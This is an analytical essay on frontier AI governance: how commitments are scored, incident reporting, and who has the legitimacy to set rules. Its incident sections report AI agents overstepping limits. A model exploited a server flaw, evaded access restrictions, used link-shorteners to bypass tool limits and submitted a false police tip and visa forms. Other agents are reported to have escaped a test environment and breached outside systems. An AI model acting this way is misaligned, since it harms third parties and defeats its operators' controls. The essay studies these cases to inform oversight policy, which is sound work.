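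The commitments Kirton had in mind, from the 2018 and 2025 summits, also matter less here than the 2023 Hiroshima code. That code is addressed to developers, so a government can keep all its own promises while developers in its country ignore the code. Some summit promises are also easy to keep. A government that promises to support AI research, for example, will usually have a research programme already.

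### Why the percentages can't be ranked

The headline figures for promises kept, 91% for governments and about half for companies, come from different assessments, so they don't show that the government-led route works better.

| Score | What earns it | How it could rise with no change in risk |
|---|---|---|
| 53%, White House commitments | Published evidence of a practice | A company describes what it already does |
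| 60%, Seoul frameworks | A published framework | A company publishes a vague one |
| 18%, median for the frameworks' content | Commitments in the text | A company adds promises it doesn't follow |
| C+, best overall grade in the index | Experts' judgement of public evidence and survey answers | A company answers more questions |
| 91%, G7 commitments of 2025 | Action by a government, with half marks for partial compliance | Leaders make easier promises |

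Compliance scores depend as much on the grading standard as on conduct. Most of the 12 companies would have done well if SaferAI had given half marks for partial compliance with the loosest reading of the Seoul commitments, and governments could not have scored 91% if the Toronto group had graded them against the practices of nuclear regulators.

Even a single company's scores can vary widely depending on what is measured. Cohere is included in METR's count but gets 8% for the content of its framework. Meta scored at least 60% overall on the White House commitments but zero on model weights. Averaging such results would hide what each one measures.

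The risk that a model helps someone build a weapon depends partly on how well its safeguards resist attack, who can steal its weights and how widely people use it. A few of the institute's 37 indicators come close to measuring this risk, since they use benchmark results on how models respond to attacks. But the institute can't assess how companies secure their model weights, because companies rarely disclose it. An overall grade also combines the benchmark results with many other indicators.

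### What a causal claim would need

Companies may score better after making a promise, or better than companies that didn't make it, for reasons other than the promise. The main difficulty in isolating the promise's effect is that careful companies tend to sign first.

Suppose an outside tester would have given company A 70 points for safety and company B 30 before either made a commitment. A then signs one, B doesn't, and neither changes its conduct. A study a year later would find A 40 points ahead, even though the commitment had no effect. The researcher needs the earlier scores to see that the gap already existed. If A has instead gone from 70 to 80 and B from 30 to 40, both have improved by 10 points, so there is no sign that the commitment helped. There would be some sign only if A had improved more than B.

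Wang and colleagues found that companies that signed earlier tended to score higher, and that the top six were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers. The promises may have worked, and worked better with time. The same pattern could also appear if the most careful companies signed first, or if the largest did and had more staff to write public documents. A single round of scores can't distinguish between these explanations.

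Companies that made the Seoul commitments score higher on average in the AI Safety Index, but signing may not be the reason. The seven signatories average 1.45 points, and the two non-signatories average 0.67. Both non-signatories are Chinese and work under different rules and habits of disclosure. The institute that publishes the index also gives credit for adhering to the Seoul commitments, so part of the gap may come from the scoring method. Mistral, which signed, scored lower than both non-signatories.

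A convincing study would need four things.

1. A measure of conduct that doesn't depend on what companies publish. An outside tester could, for example, try the same set of attacks on every company's safeguards and count how many succeed.
2. The same measure from before the promise.
3. Similar companies that didn't make the promise, or made it later.
4. Some way to separate the promise from other changes at the same time, such as new laws, lawsuits and customers' demands.

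Nobody seems to have collected the second item before July 2023. Testers could rebuild part of it by attacking old models that companies have kept, though not the filters that surrounded them. Researchers have a little more to work with for the third item, because companies joined the White House commitments in July 2023, September 2023 and July 2024, and a study could look for a change after each date. King and Lenox, who studied the chemical industry, had hundreds of non-members and federal emissions records to draw on, while frontier AI has about a dozen leading developers and no equivalent record.

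Companies can also promise what they already do, since a company that helps write a commitment will naturally propose its existing practices. Anthropic, for example, published its safety framework eight months before the companies at the Seoul summit promised to publish such documents.

### A disclosure in October 2026

Scores are weak evidence of how the instruments perform when something goes wrong. On 9 October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use.

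Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour by Claude. It exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. It also worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic said the real-world effects were minimal and the cases were much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported on 30 July and 9 September.

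Two of the cases are fairly well documented. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026), Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One was a police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. In the other case, a model filled in visa applications on the State Department's website. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, quote an official as saying that the department processed none of the applications and that no system was compromised. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* gives the date the police found out.

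- May: A model submits one visa application.
- 18 July: Claude Haiku 4.5 submits the false tip.
- August: A model submits 19 more visa applications.
- Late September: Anthropic discovers the incidents, according to the White House.
- 29 September: Anthropic and five other companies sign a voluntary accord on AI safety with the White House.
- 7 October: Anthropic tells the Philadelphia police.
- 8 October: Anthropic tells the State Department.
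- 9 October: Anthropic briefs a White House task force and publishes its report. The task force demands that all AI companies report incidents immediately.

The police learned after 81 days that an AI model had written the tip, and the State Department learned of the first visa form after about five months.

| Instrument | Did it require a report of these events? | To whom | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
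| White House commitments (2023) | Only a general promise to share information about risks | Companies and governments | No deadline |
| Hiroshima code (2023) | Developers should share information, but the code doesn't define an incident | Governments, other developers, academics and civil society | No deadline |
| Seoul commitments (2024) | No | Trusted actors, for withheld details, "as appropriate" | No deadline |
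| EU code of practice (2025) | Only if the incident is "serious", which these probably weren't | The EU AI Office | 2 to 15 days |
| California's SB 53 (in force since 2026) | Only for a "critical safety incident", which these probably weren't | The state's emergency services office | 15 days from discovery |
| Task force statement (9 October 2026) | Yes, but it came after Anthropic's report | The government, those affected and the public | "Immediately" |

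None of the instruments in force beforehand clearly obliged Anthropic to tell anyone. The Seoul commitments cover frontier models, which by July 2026 no longer included Claude Haiku 4.5, the model in the Philadelphia case. The European and Californian rules set deadlines, but lawmakers wrote them for much worse events. Under the AI Act, a serious incident involves harm such as a death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. California's definition centres on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risk. A false murder tip could waste detectives' time and hurt a grieving family, but it hardly fits either definition.

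Tighter deadlines would not have helped much, because they run from when a company learns of an incident. Anthropic learned of these incidents in late September and told the police on 7 October, at most about two weeks later. Nearly all of the 81 days passed before Anthropic noticed anything. The police could hardly have discovered the source, since a false tip from a model looks like a false tip from a person. A duty to monitor what test models do on the open internet would have shortened the delay, but none of the voluntary texts sets one out in any detail.

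American agencies moved towards this a week later, when NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) set out ten voluntary practices for incidents in training and testing. Two cover how to watch for unexpected activity and make sure that the monitors work. Three more cover reporting to the affected parties, to the government and to the public.

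The agencies also defined a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's controls or policies. Claude's use of link-shortening services fits this definition fairly well. The Philadelphia tip fits it less well. The definition covers "implicit" policies, presumably including a ban on lying to the police, but Anthropic had told the model to invent tasks and perform them, so a company reluctant to report could argue that it had instructed the action.

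The task force's leaders were much blunter in their statement, writing that notifying the government and repairing the harm "is not optional" and that they would not tolerate delay. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, describes the demand as a rare attempt by this administration to exert more power over AI developers. But the officials named no penalty for staying silent, as Curi and colleagues point out, and they cited no law. For companies outside Washington's reach, compliance is in effect voluntary, although they never agreed to the demand.

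### The case that companies' promises changed conduct

The safety frameworks are the best evidence for the company route. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before the Seoul summit opened, DeepMind by only a few days. The other nine companies on METR's list, including Naver, G42, Amazon and Nvidia, published afterwards, and most had shown little sign of writing a framework before. They had promised to publish by a certain date, and outsiders could see whether they did. It is unlikely that all nine would have published within 19 months without the promise, although new European rules were also approaching.

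The EU and California then built their rules partly on these frameworks, as Stelling and colleagues note. A legislature can more easily require a document that a dozen companies have already written than a new kind of document. Companies also sometimes act on their frameworks, as OpenAI did when it applied its own threshold to Astra, somewhat to its own disadvantage.

A supporter could also cite the October disclosure. Anthropic told the agencies about the visa forms and published an account, though nobody had found out about the forms and it had no clear duty to reveal them. It wrote that it had also suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, and it presented the report as part of an effort to publish more often about how its models behave.

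However, the frameworks are thin and getting weaker where it matters. Half of them score 18% or less, and the four leading developers have retreated from their pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have a durable replacement. If developers drop promises once they become hard to keep, those promises changed conduct mainly while they demanded little.

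The October disclosure is also weaker evidence than it looks, again because of selection. The public learns only of the incidents that companies choose to reveal, so an honest company may look worse than a secretive one. Anthropic was also under pressure from a member of Congress by then. In a follow-up letter about earlier incidents, Rep. Casar's office had asked for the company's internal rules on when it must tell the government and those affected. Such questions give a company reasons to disclose that have little to do with any commitment.

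The promise at Seoul probably led several companies to publish frameworks that they would otherwise have published later or not at all. There is much less reason to think that it made them build safer models.

### The case that governments changed conduct

Supporters of the government-led route can claim some of the same evidence. The British and South Korean governments brokered the Seoul commitments, and the frameworks were due by the next government summit. Without a summit, there might have been no deadline. Governments also created the institutes that test models, and developers have fixed flaws that those institutes found, so this change in conduct can be traced to the testing. Fixes such as OpenAI's prevent attackers from using those flaws, regardless of how any company scores.

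The White House accord is a newer example. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). It is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Just under ten weeks later, the companies agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December and set dates in January for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). These dates are sooner than any that a summit declaration has got companies to accept.

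The counterargument is that the declarations themselves contributed little to this. The institutes get access to models through agreements with developers, and the British taskforce that became the first institute existed before the Bletchley summit. The companies that agreed to the accord were dealing with a government that had blocked two of Anthropic's models in June. They may have agreed because of that power, in which case another government could copy the accord's text and get nothing. Governments also have a poor record of keeping their own demanding promises, such as the shared risk thresholds that ministers planned at Seoul.

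The accord's first deadline also concerns only the hiring of auditors. The companies will hire their own auditors, which is normal in financial auditing but has caused trouble there. In the chemical industry, compulsory outside audits had no clear effect on emissions or accidents. But auditors with access to test logs could at least notice sooner than Anthropic did that a model was filling in visa forms. If they also published the same figures every year, researchers would finally have a measure of conduct that doesn't rely on the companies' own accounts.

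## Who has the right to set the rules

Even if companies kept every promise and the promises made everyone safer, people could still object that nobody had asked them. At a summit in Barbados in November 2026, Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados said that a frontier AI company should have to pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that she added that small states often get no chance to comment on "the rules that affect them". This objection is about who decided how much risk Barbadians should bear, so better auditing would not answer it.

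### Three tests of legitimacy

Political scientists developed the usual tests of legitimacy while studying the European Union, which makes rules for 27 countries whose voters do not elect a common government. In *Governing in Europe*, Scharpf (1999) used Lincoln's phrases "by the people" and "for the people" to distinguish two kinds of legitimacy. Rules have input legitimacy when they respond to what the governed want, usually because the governed or their representatives helped make them. They have output legitimacy when they solve problems the governed share.

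Schmidt's *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* added a test called throughput for the process between input and output. It covers how well the process works, whether decision-makers are accountable, how much outsiders can see, and whether interested groups are heard.

For example, a town council might have to decide whether to allow a chemical plant. Its decision has input legitimacy because residents elected the council. It has throughput legitimacy if the council publishes the safety study and answers questions at a hearing, and output legitimacy if the plant then runs for years without a leak. If the council approved the plant at a secret meeting, the decision would lack throughput legitimacy even if no accident ever happened.

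Success on one test of legitimacy doesn't fully make up for failure on another. Schmidt (2019), in *Is there a deficit of throughput legitimacy in the EU?*, argues that throughput is indispensable but no substitute for input or output. A company that published every safety test result would be more open, but the people affected would still have had no part in its decision.

Public input is hardest to achieve between countries, because there is no world electorate. According to *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), democratic procedures will probably look different internationally than within a country. For now, public input depends mostly on which governments take part and how well each represents its own people.

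| Route | Who takes part (input) | How open and accountable it is (throughput) | What it has achieved (output) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company commitments | Companies, with a few governments as brokers | Companies publish frameworks and mostly judge themselves | Published frameworks; some delayed releases |
| Summits | From 10 to 87 countries and the EU, depending on the text | Officials negotiate in private and publish the result | A deadline for company frameworks; a network of testers; no shared thresholds |
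| G7 | Seven governments and the EU, with guests | Leaders meet in private and publish the result | A code of conduct; company reports that nobody verifies |
| UN | All 193 member states, though five have a veto in the Security Council | Many speeches and reports are public | A scientific panel and a yearly dialogue; no safety rules for frontier models |

### The argument against company rule-making

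The case that companies have no right to set these rules rests on three premises.

1. People who bear a serious risk should have a say in the rules about it.
2. Frontier AI exposes people everywhere to serious risk.
3. Company commitments give most of those people no say.
4. Company commitments therefore lack legitimacy as rules for frontier AI.

At the Barbados summit, UN Secretary-General António Guterres endorsed a version of premise 1, that countries exposed to AI should have a voice in decisions about it (EconoTimes, *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence*, 2026). The premise is plausible for rules but not for every decision. Drivers put pedestrians at risk, and pedestrians get a say in the traffic laws but not a vote on each journey. Having a say also doesn't mean having a veto. If any exposed country could block a model, one government could deprive all the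 others of a useful medical tool.

The US government has disputed the most extreme version of premise 2. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* reports that White House science adviser Michael Kratsios called existential risk an "ideological fixation" at an earlier Security Council discussion. But the argument requires only serious harm that crosses borders, not human extinction. In September 2026, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), the Australian prime minister revealed that one of OpenAI's agents had got into official health data. The same US administration had already restricted two of Anthropic's models on national security grounds, so it evidently accepts that a model can endanger people who never bought it.

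Premise 3 is too sweeping as often stated. Americans have some say through their own laws, as Europeans do through the AI Act, and the British and South Korean governments helped broker the Seoul commitments. Barbadians have much less say. They can refuse to buy a company's product, but that doesn't protect their bank from an AI agent someone else is running.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion needs a qualification, because a company needs nobody's permission to be more careful than the law requires. If it refuses to answer questions about nerve agents, it mainly restricts itself. It needs some right to decide for others only when it judges that the remaining risk is low enough to release a model. When OpenAI made that judgement about Astra, it was also deciding for hospitals and power grids in countries that had no say.

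*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), which proposes a scale for rating AI governance, gives its lowest legitimacy rating to private decision-makers who exercise "quasi-governmental authority" without democratic authorisation or accountability to those affected. When a drug or an aircraft could kill strangers, a public authority usually decides whether it is safe enough to sell. AI companies are making the same kind of decision, so even though they give orders to nobody, it is hard to accept that they have no quasi-governmental authority.

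### Expertise, speed and consent

Defenders of company rules can point out that developers know the most about how their models fail. Kirton writes that no G7 leader is an expert on AI and that all have minimal knowledge of recent developments. This gap in knowledge is a good reason to ask companies for evidence, but a much weaker reason to let them set the rules, because technical knowledge can't settle how many deaths are worth risking for faster drug discovery. Governments can also hire experts, as Britain's AI Security Institute has done.

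Companies also act faster. OpenAI decided on its own to pause some of its work on Astra, whereas an international body might have needed months to agree on a meeting. The need for speed justifies letting a company act first, but it doesn't give the company the right to set the rules.

The argument from consent is that governments have let companies release these models, and more than a billion people have chosen to use them. But users cannot consent on behalf of other people, even if they may have accepted a risk to themselves. Most governments could not keep out the effects of a foreign model, so their silence is also poor evidence of consent. Guterres claimed the opposite at a UN meeting in Geneva in July 2026, describing AI as an experiment on societies "without a plan and without consent" (United Nations' *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses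 Safety, Human Rights*).

Several of the chief executives have said publicly that they should not be making these decisions alone, which makes the defence based on consent harder to sustain.

### The same argument applied to governments

Governments do not automatically have the right to set the rules just because companies lack it. About a tenth of the world's people live in the G7 countries, and China, the home of the strongest open models, is not a member. If the G7 set rules for frontier AI, most people exposed to the risk would have no say, as is the case when companies set them.

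A G7 government still differs from a company in that voters can remove it, courts can review what it does, and its authority to regulate companies on its own territory is hardly in doubt. But that authority doesn't extend to deciding how much risk people in Barbados should accept. Summits that include more countries have a related weakness, because the host shapes the agenda. Britain focused its 2023 summit on severe risks, while India gave more attention to access and development in 2026. India had good reasons, but the other countries didn't vote to make dangerous models a lower priority.

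Most countries also lack the means to check what they are told. A government without a safety institute might have no scientist able to judge the quality of a test done in London or Washington. According to allAfrica, the UN's scientific panel on AI emphasised in November 2026 the value of countries testing systems in their own languages, since models can be less safe in them. Countries that can't run such tests gain less from attending meetings.

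### Chief executives at the leaders' table

On 17 June 2026, G7 leaders held a working lunch in Evian, France, with more than a dozen heads of AI companies. Kirton notes that it was only the second time business representatives had joined G7 leaders in a formal session during a summit. The first was a meeting with internet executives at Deauville in 2011.

Axios' *New global order* (2026) describes the chief executives as "treated as peers" of the heads of government. Some posed with President Macron in front of a French flag, in the chair that a visiting president would normally take. Sam Altman of OpenAI told the leaders, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine." He said no single lab should make the decisions. Newsday (2026) reports that he also asked for an international forum to set accepted testing standards and provide impartial risk analysis.

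Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for a "U.S.-led standards body" that would work closely with other democracies. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, also expected the United States to lead. In Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026), he described creating standards as a "pathway" to continued access to frontier models.

That link to access would give such a body real power but weaken its claim to rest on consent. Five days before the lunch, the US government had ordered the restrictions that took Anthropic's newest models offline worldwide. Macron called the order a "strictly nationalist" reaction. If a country could keep its access to the best models only by accepting standards written mostly in Washington, it would probably accept them, but its agreement would be weak evidence that it thought they were fair.

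The lunch also does badly on openness. The press could not attend, so the public had to rely on remarks that participants later confirmed or described. In the published outcome, leaders agreed on "impartial evaluations and common standards" in methods for assessing AI models. Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, quotes this wording and argues that the summit did not explain how a framework that excludes China could claim universal legitimacy.

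The executives' presence is easier to defend than the secrecy, because leaders were discussing technology they did not understand well and needed to hear from the people who build it. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends accepting the companies' proposal, but involving governments and civil society in writing the standards and making the standards enforceable. It warns that otherwise companies would get uniform technical rules, which suit their business, and governments would only appear to act.

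### The Security Council hears from the companies

On 23 September 2026, the UN Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. France convened it. The speakers included Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Clément Delangue of Hugging Face and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel.

BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reports that Altman told the Council the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone". Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) details what Altman, Amodei and Delangue requested. Altman wanted common standards for measuring frontier models' capabilities and risks. Amodei proposed global testing standards, ways for states to verify each other's commitments,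 and narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. OpenAI's agents had attacked Delangue's company in July, and he suggested requiring companies to share full records of what their agents do. He also warned about unequal access to powerful AI.

According to Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, Bengio told the Council that companies that want limits could slow down by themselves: "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can." The free-rider problem partly explains why they don't, because a company can sincerely ask for a rule that also binds its rivals and keep racing until it gets one. But Bengio is right that racing is still a choice, and a company that keeps making it has no special claim to be trusted to decide on limits.

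Kratsios, speaking for the United States, opposed international rules, saying that worries about control were no reason to constrain AI with a "new global governance structure" (ABC News, *Tech leaders to UN*, 2026). British foreign secretary Ed Miliband took the opposite view, agreeing with the company heads that preventing disaster could not be left to them. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against countries "banding together" in a technology clique and forcing others to take sides.

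Russia's position was closer to the American one than might be expected. According to 尚 and 谭 (2026), in the Chinese-language Xinhua report *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a Russian envoy argued that each state should decide for itself how to keep AI under human control. The envoy also argued that international talks should be inclusive, based on consensus and between governments.

Self-interest surely plays a part in the American objection, but the objection also raises a serious point about input legitimacy. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, called the White House "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance" (Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026)). American voters couldn't remove the officials of a UN agency the way they can remove a president whose AI policy they dislike. But Barbadians can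 make the same argument, since they can't vote out the government in Washington or the board of OpenAI. If every nation should govern itself, each has a reason to object when another country's companies expose it to harm.

The UN Security Council is an odd place to settle who sets the rules. It can bind all member states, which no AI summit can do, but the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto a resolution. Stimson Center's *AI on the Agenda* notes that the Council's permanent membership still reflects the world of 1945. A Council rule would have great legal force but only a moderate claim to represent everyone. The American position makes such a rule very unlikely for now.

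### The UN panel and Guterres's one-year deadline

The General Assembly, where every member state has one vote, has a broader claim to set the rules. In August 2025 it created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance (Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*). The panel's 40 experts come from all regions and serve in a personal capacity. The panel is meant to give all governments the same evidence, including those with no testers of their own.

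The panel does better on the test of participation than any company's advisory committee, but nobody elected its members. In June 2026 it warned that AI could cause "catastrophic harm", according to UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*, and it has since described how OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment. Bengio went further at the Security Council and called for licensing of frontier AI. He may well be right, but licensing is a political choice as well as a scientific one. If governments see the panel as campaigning for one policy, those that oppose the policy will find the panel's evidence easier to ignore.

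The first Dialogue took place in Geneva in July 2026. Guterres later said that 111 of the countries there had never taken part in any discussion on AI, a large gain in participation. But the meeting was mainly for discussion, and GDN Online reported that it was "not intended to forge a treaty".

At the summit that the UN and Barbados held in Bridgetown on 23 November, Guterres called for a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent and credible oversight, and urged states to develop it within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries that could not otherwise carry out these measures.

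The following day he told the Security Council that accountability must reach the companies. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) quotes his comparison with aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, which earned trust "because we acted to hold their makers to account". Aviation is the most useful comparison here. Nearly every country belongs to the UN agency that sets standards for civil aviation, and national authorities certify aircraft and can ground them. Wide membership and demanding rules can evidently go together, at least where a country can turn away a plane that falls below the standard, but it is much harder to turn away an AI model that anyone can download.

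Guterres argues that the UN has the right to lead because it is the only body that represents the whole world. But it represents governments, some of which were never freely elected. In the General Assembly, Barbados, with fewer than 300,000 people, has the same vote as India, with more than 1.4 billion. This is fair to states and gives Barbados a voice it would not have at the G7, but a rule passed by a large majority of states could still lack the support of most of the people it affected.

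The proposal also has practical problems. According to allAfrica, the formal call from Bridgetown is for states to "begin discussions", which they could do without ever finishing a framework. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue the deadline. Two months before the call, the United States, where most leading closed models come from, told the Council that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation.

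### Does a wider group write weaker rules?

A larger group would be expected to agree on less, and the New Delhi Declaration, which has many endorsers and does not mention testing, fits that expectation. At New Delhi, Kratsios said that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI (SpaceDaily's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026)), yet the United States is listed as an endorser. A text that such a government can comfortably endorse is unlikely to require much of American companies.

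But larger groups have sometimes backed stronger texts than smaller ones. The larger group at Seoul planned shared risk thresholds, which the smaller group had not done a day earlier. The Paris Call had fewer backers than September's Call for Control, but its wording was softer.

The number of signatories is a poor guide to how strong an agreement's wording is, and a simple model of consensus helps to explain why. Each government has a limit on how strong a testing rule it would sign. If every government must agree, the lowest limit determines the text.

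| Group | Highest score that each government would accept | Strongest text they can all sign |
|---|---|---|
| Five governments | 8, 8, 7, 6, 2 | 2 |
| The same five and 100 more | 8, 8, 7, 6, 2, and 6 for each newcomer | 2 |
| The first group without its most reluctant member | 8, 8, 7, 6 | 6 |

In this model, the most reluctant government limits how strong a text can be, so adding members can never strengthen it. A larger group is more likely to include a government that wants very little, but once one reluctant government has set the limit, adding 100 moderately willing ones does not weaken the text further. The number of members therefore matters less than which government is the most reluctant. That government may also be the one whose participation the others most need, as the absence of the United States and China from the September call showed.

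The model also leaves out that governments change their positions. At Bletchley in 2023, under a different president, the United States supported pre-release testing. The US election that followed changed what governments could agree on more than adding dozens of new members did.

Amodei tries to avoid the trade-off by proposing narrow agreements on subjects where even reluctant governments would accept a strong rule. His example is a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Almost every state already belongs to a treaty that bans developing them by any means, which shows that such a rule can win wide support but also means that a new ban would add little by itself. The treaty has no formal system for verifying that members obey it, and governments would find it much harder to agree on one.

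Incident reporting looks more promising. Bengio, Altman, Amodei and Delangue disagree on many issues, but all four asked for international arrangements to report or disclose AI incidents. The Center on International Cooperation describes a narrow deal between the United States and China on incident reporting. A reporting rule would give countries like Barbados information they now have no right to receive, though it would not stop a company from releasing a dangerous model.

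### Small groups or a universal body

Kirton favors the small group because the G7's members have similar interests, a record of inventing AI governance at their own summits, and a shared wish to spare companies eight different sets of rules. Brookings cites the Financial Action Task Force as a precedent. The G7 created it in 1989 to set standards against money laundering, and countries that ignore those standards risk being blacklisted, with serious consequences for their banks. The task force is a good example of what a small group can achieve and of why outsiders resent such groups, since its standards apply to countries that had no part in writing the original rules.

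Money laundering differs from frontier AI because the G7 countries controlled so much of world finance that others could hardly do without them. They have less control over AI, since the leading Chinese open models are only months behind the closed ones. Tabassi, Renda and Wyckoff (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, note that China aims to build an alternative structure for governing AI. If it succeeds, a G7 standard wouldn't cover models that anyone in a G7 country can download. Excluding China would then make the rules less effective as well as less representative.

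Scholars who favour a wider body point to harms that cross borders. Oweke, in *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global*, argues that the present patchwork of standards can create or worsen such harms, and that a central coordinating mechanism could help. The UN is the obvious candidate, but Nabil, in *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, thinks a single global agency would struggle with problems as varied as those AI raises, and would rather update existing UN bodies. This objection also applies to CeSIA's proposal for an AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, although it has less force if the agency deals only with severe risks from frontier models.

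Governments could divide the rule-making between two bodies. A small group with capable testers could write the technical methods, and a universal body, such as the UN General Assembly, could decide which risks matter and whether the methods are acceptable. This would work only if the universal body could send the methods back for revision. Otherwise it would be approving what a few governments and companies had already decided.

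*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that people recognise authority through their own institutions, so countries can share principles more easily than institutional forms. This gives reason to doubt that any single design would satisfy everyone. The principles the paper recommends include a way to challenge decisions, impartial review and effective redress. None of the voluntary instruments gives someone harmed abroad any of these. A Barbadian bank that lost money to an American company's agent could complain to the company, ask its own government to protest, or hire a lawyer in California.

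Mottley's proposal would give a small state some control without waiting for a world body. Asked whether her government should have a "kill switch" for a company's models in an emergency, she said yes, and that it should be a condition of the sale. Macron made a similar argument for larger markets, that companies should accept the principles of the Paris Call in return for access. The French and wider European market is big enough that losing access would matter to a company, but a company could stop selling to Barbados with little loss. Even a working switch would cut off only the models Barbados had bought, leaving its banks exposed to agents running elsewhere.
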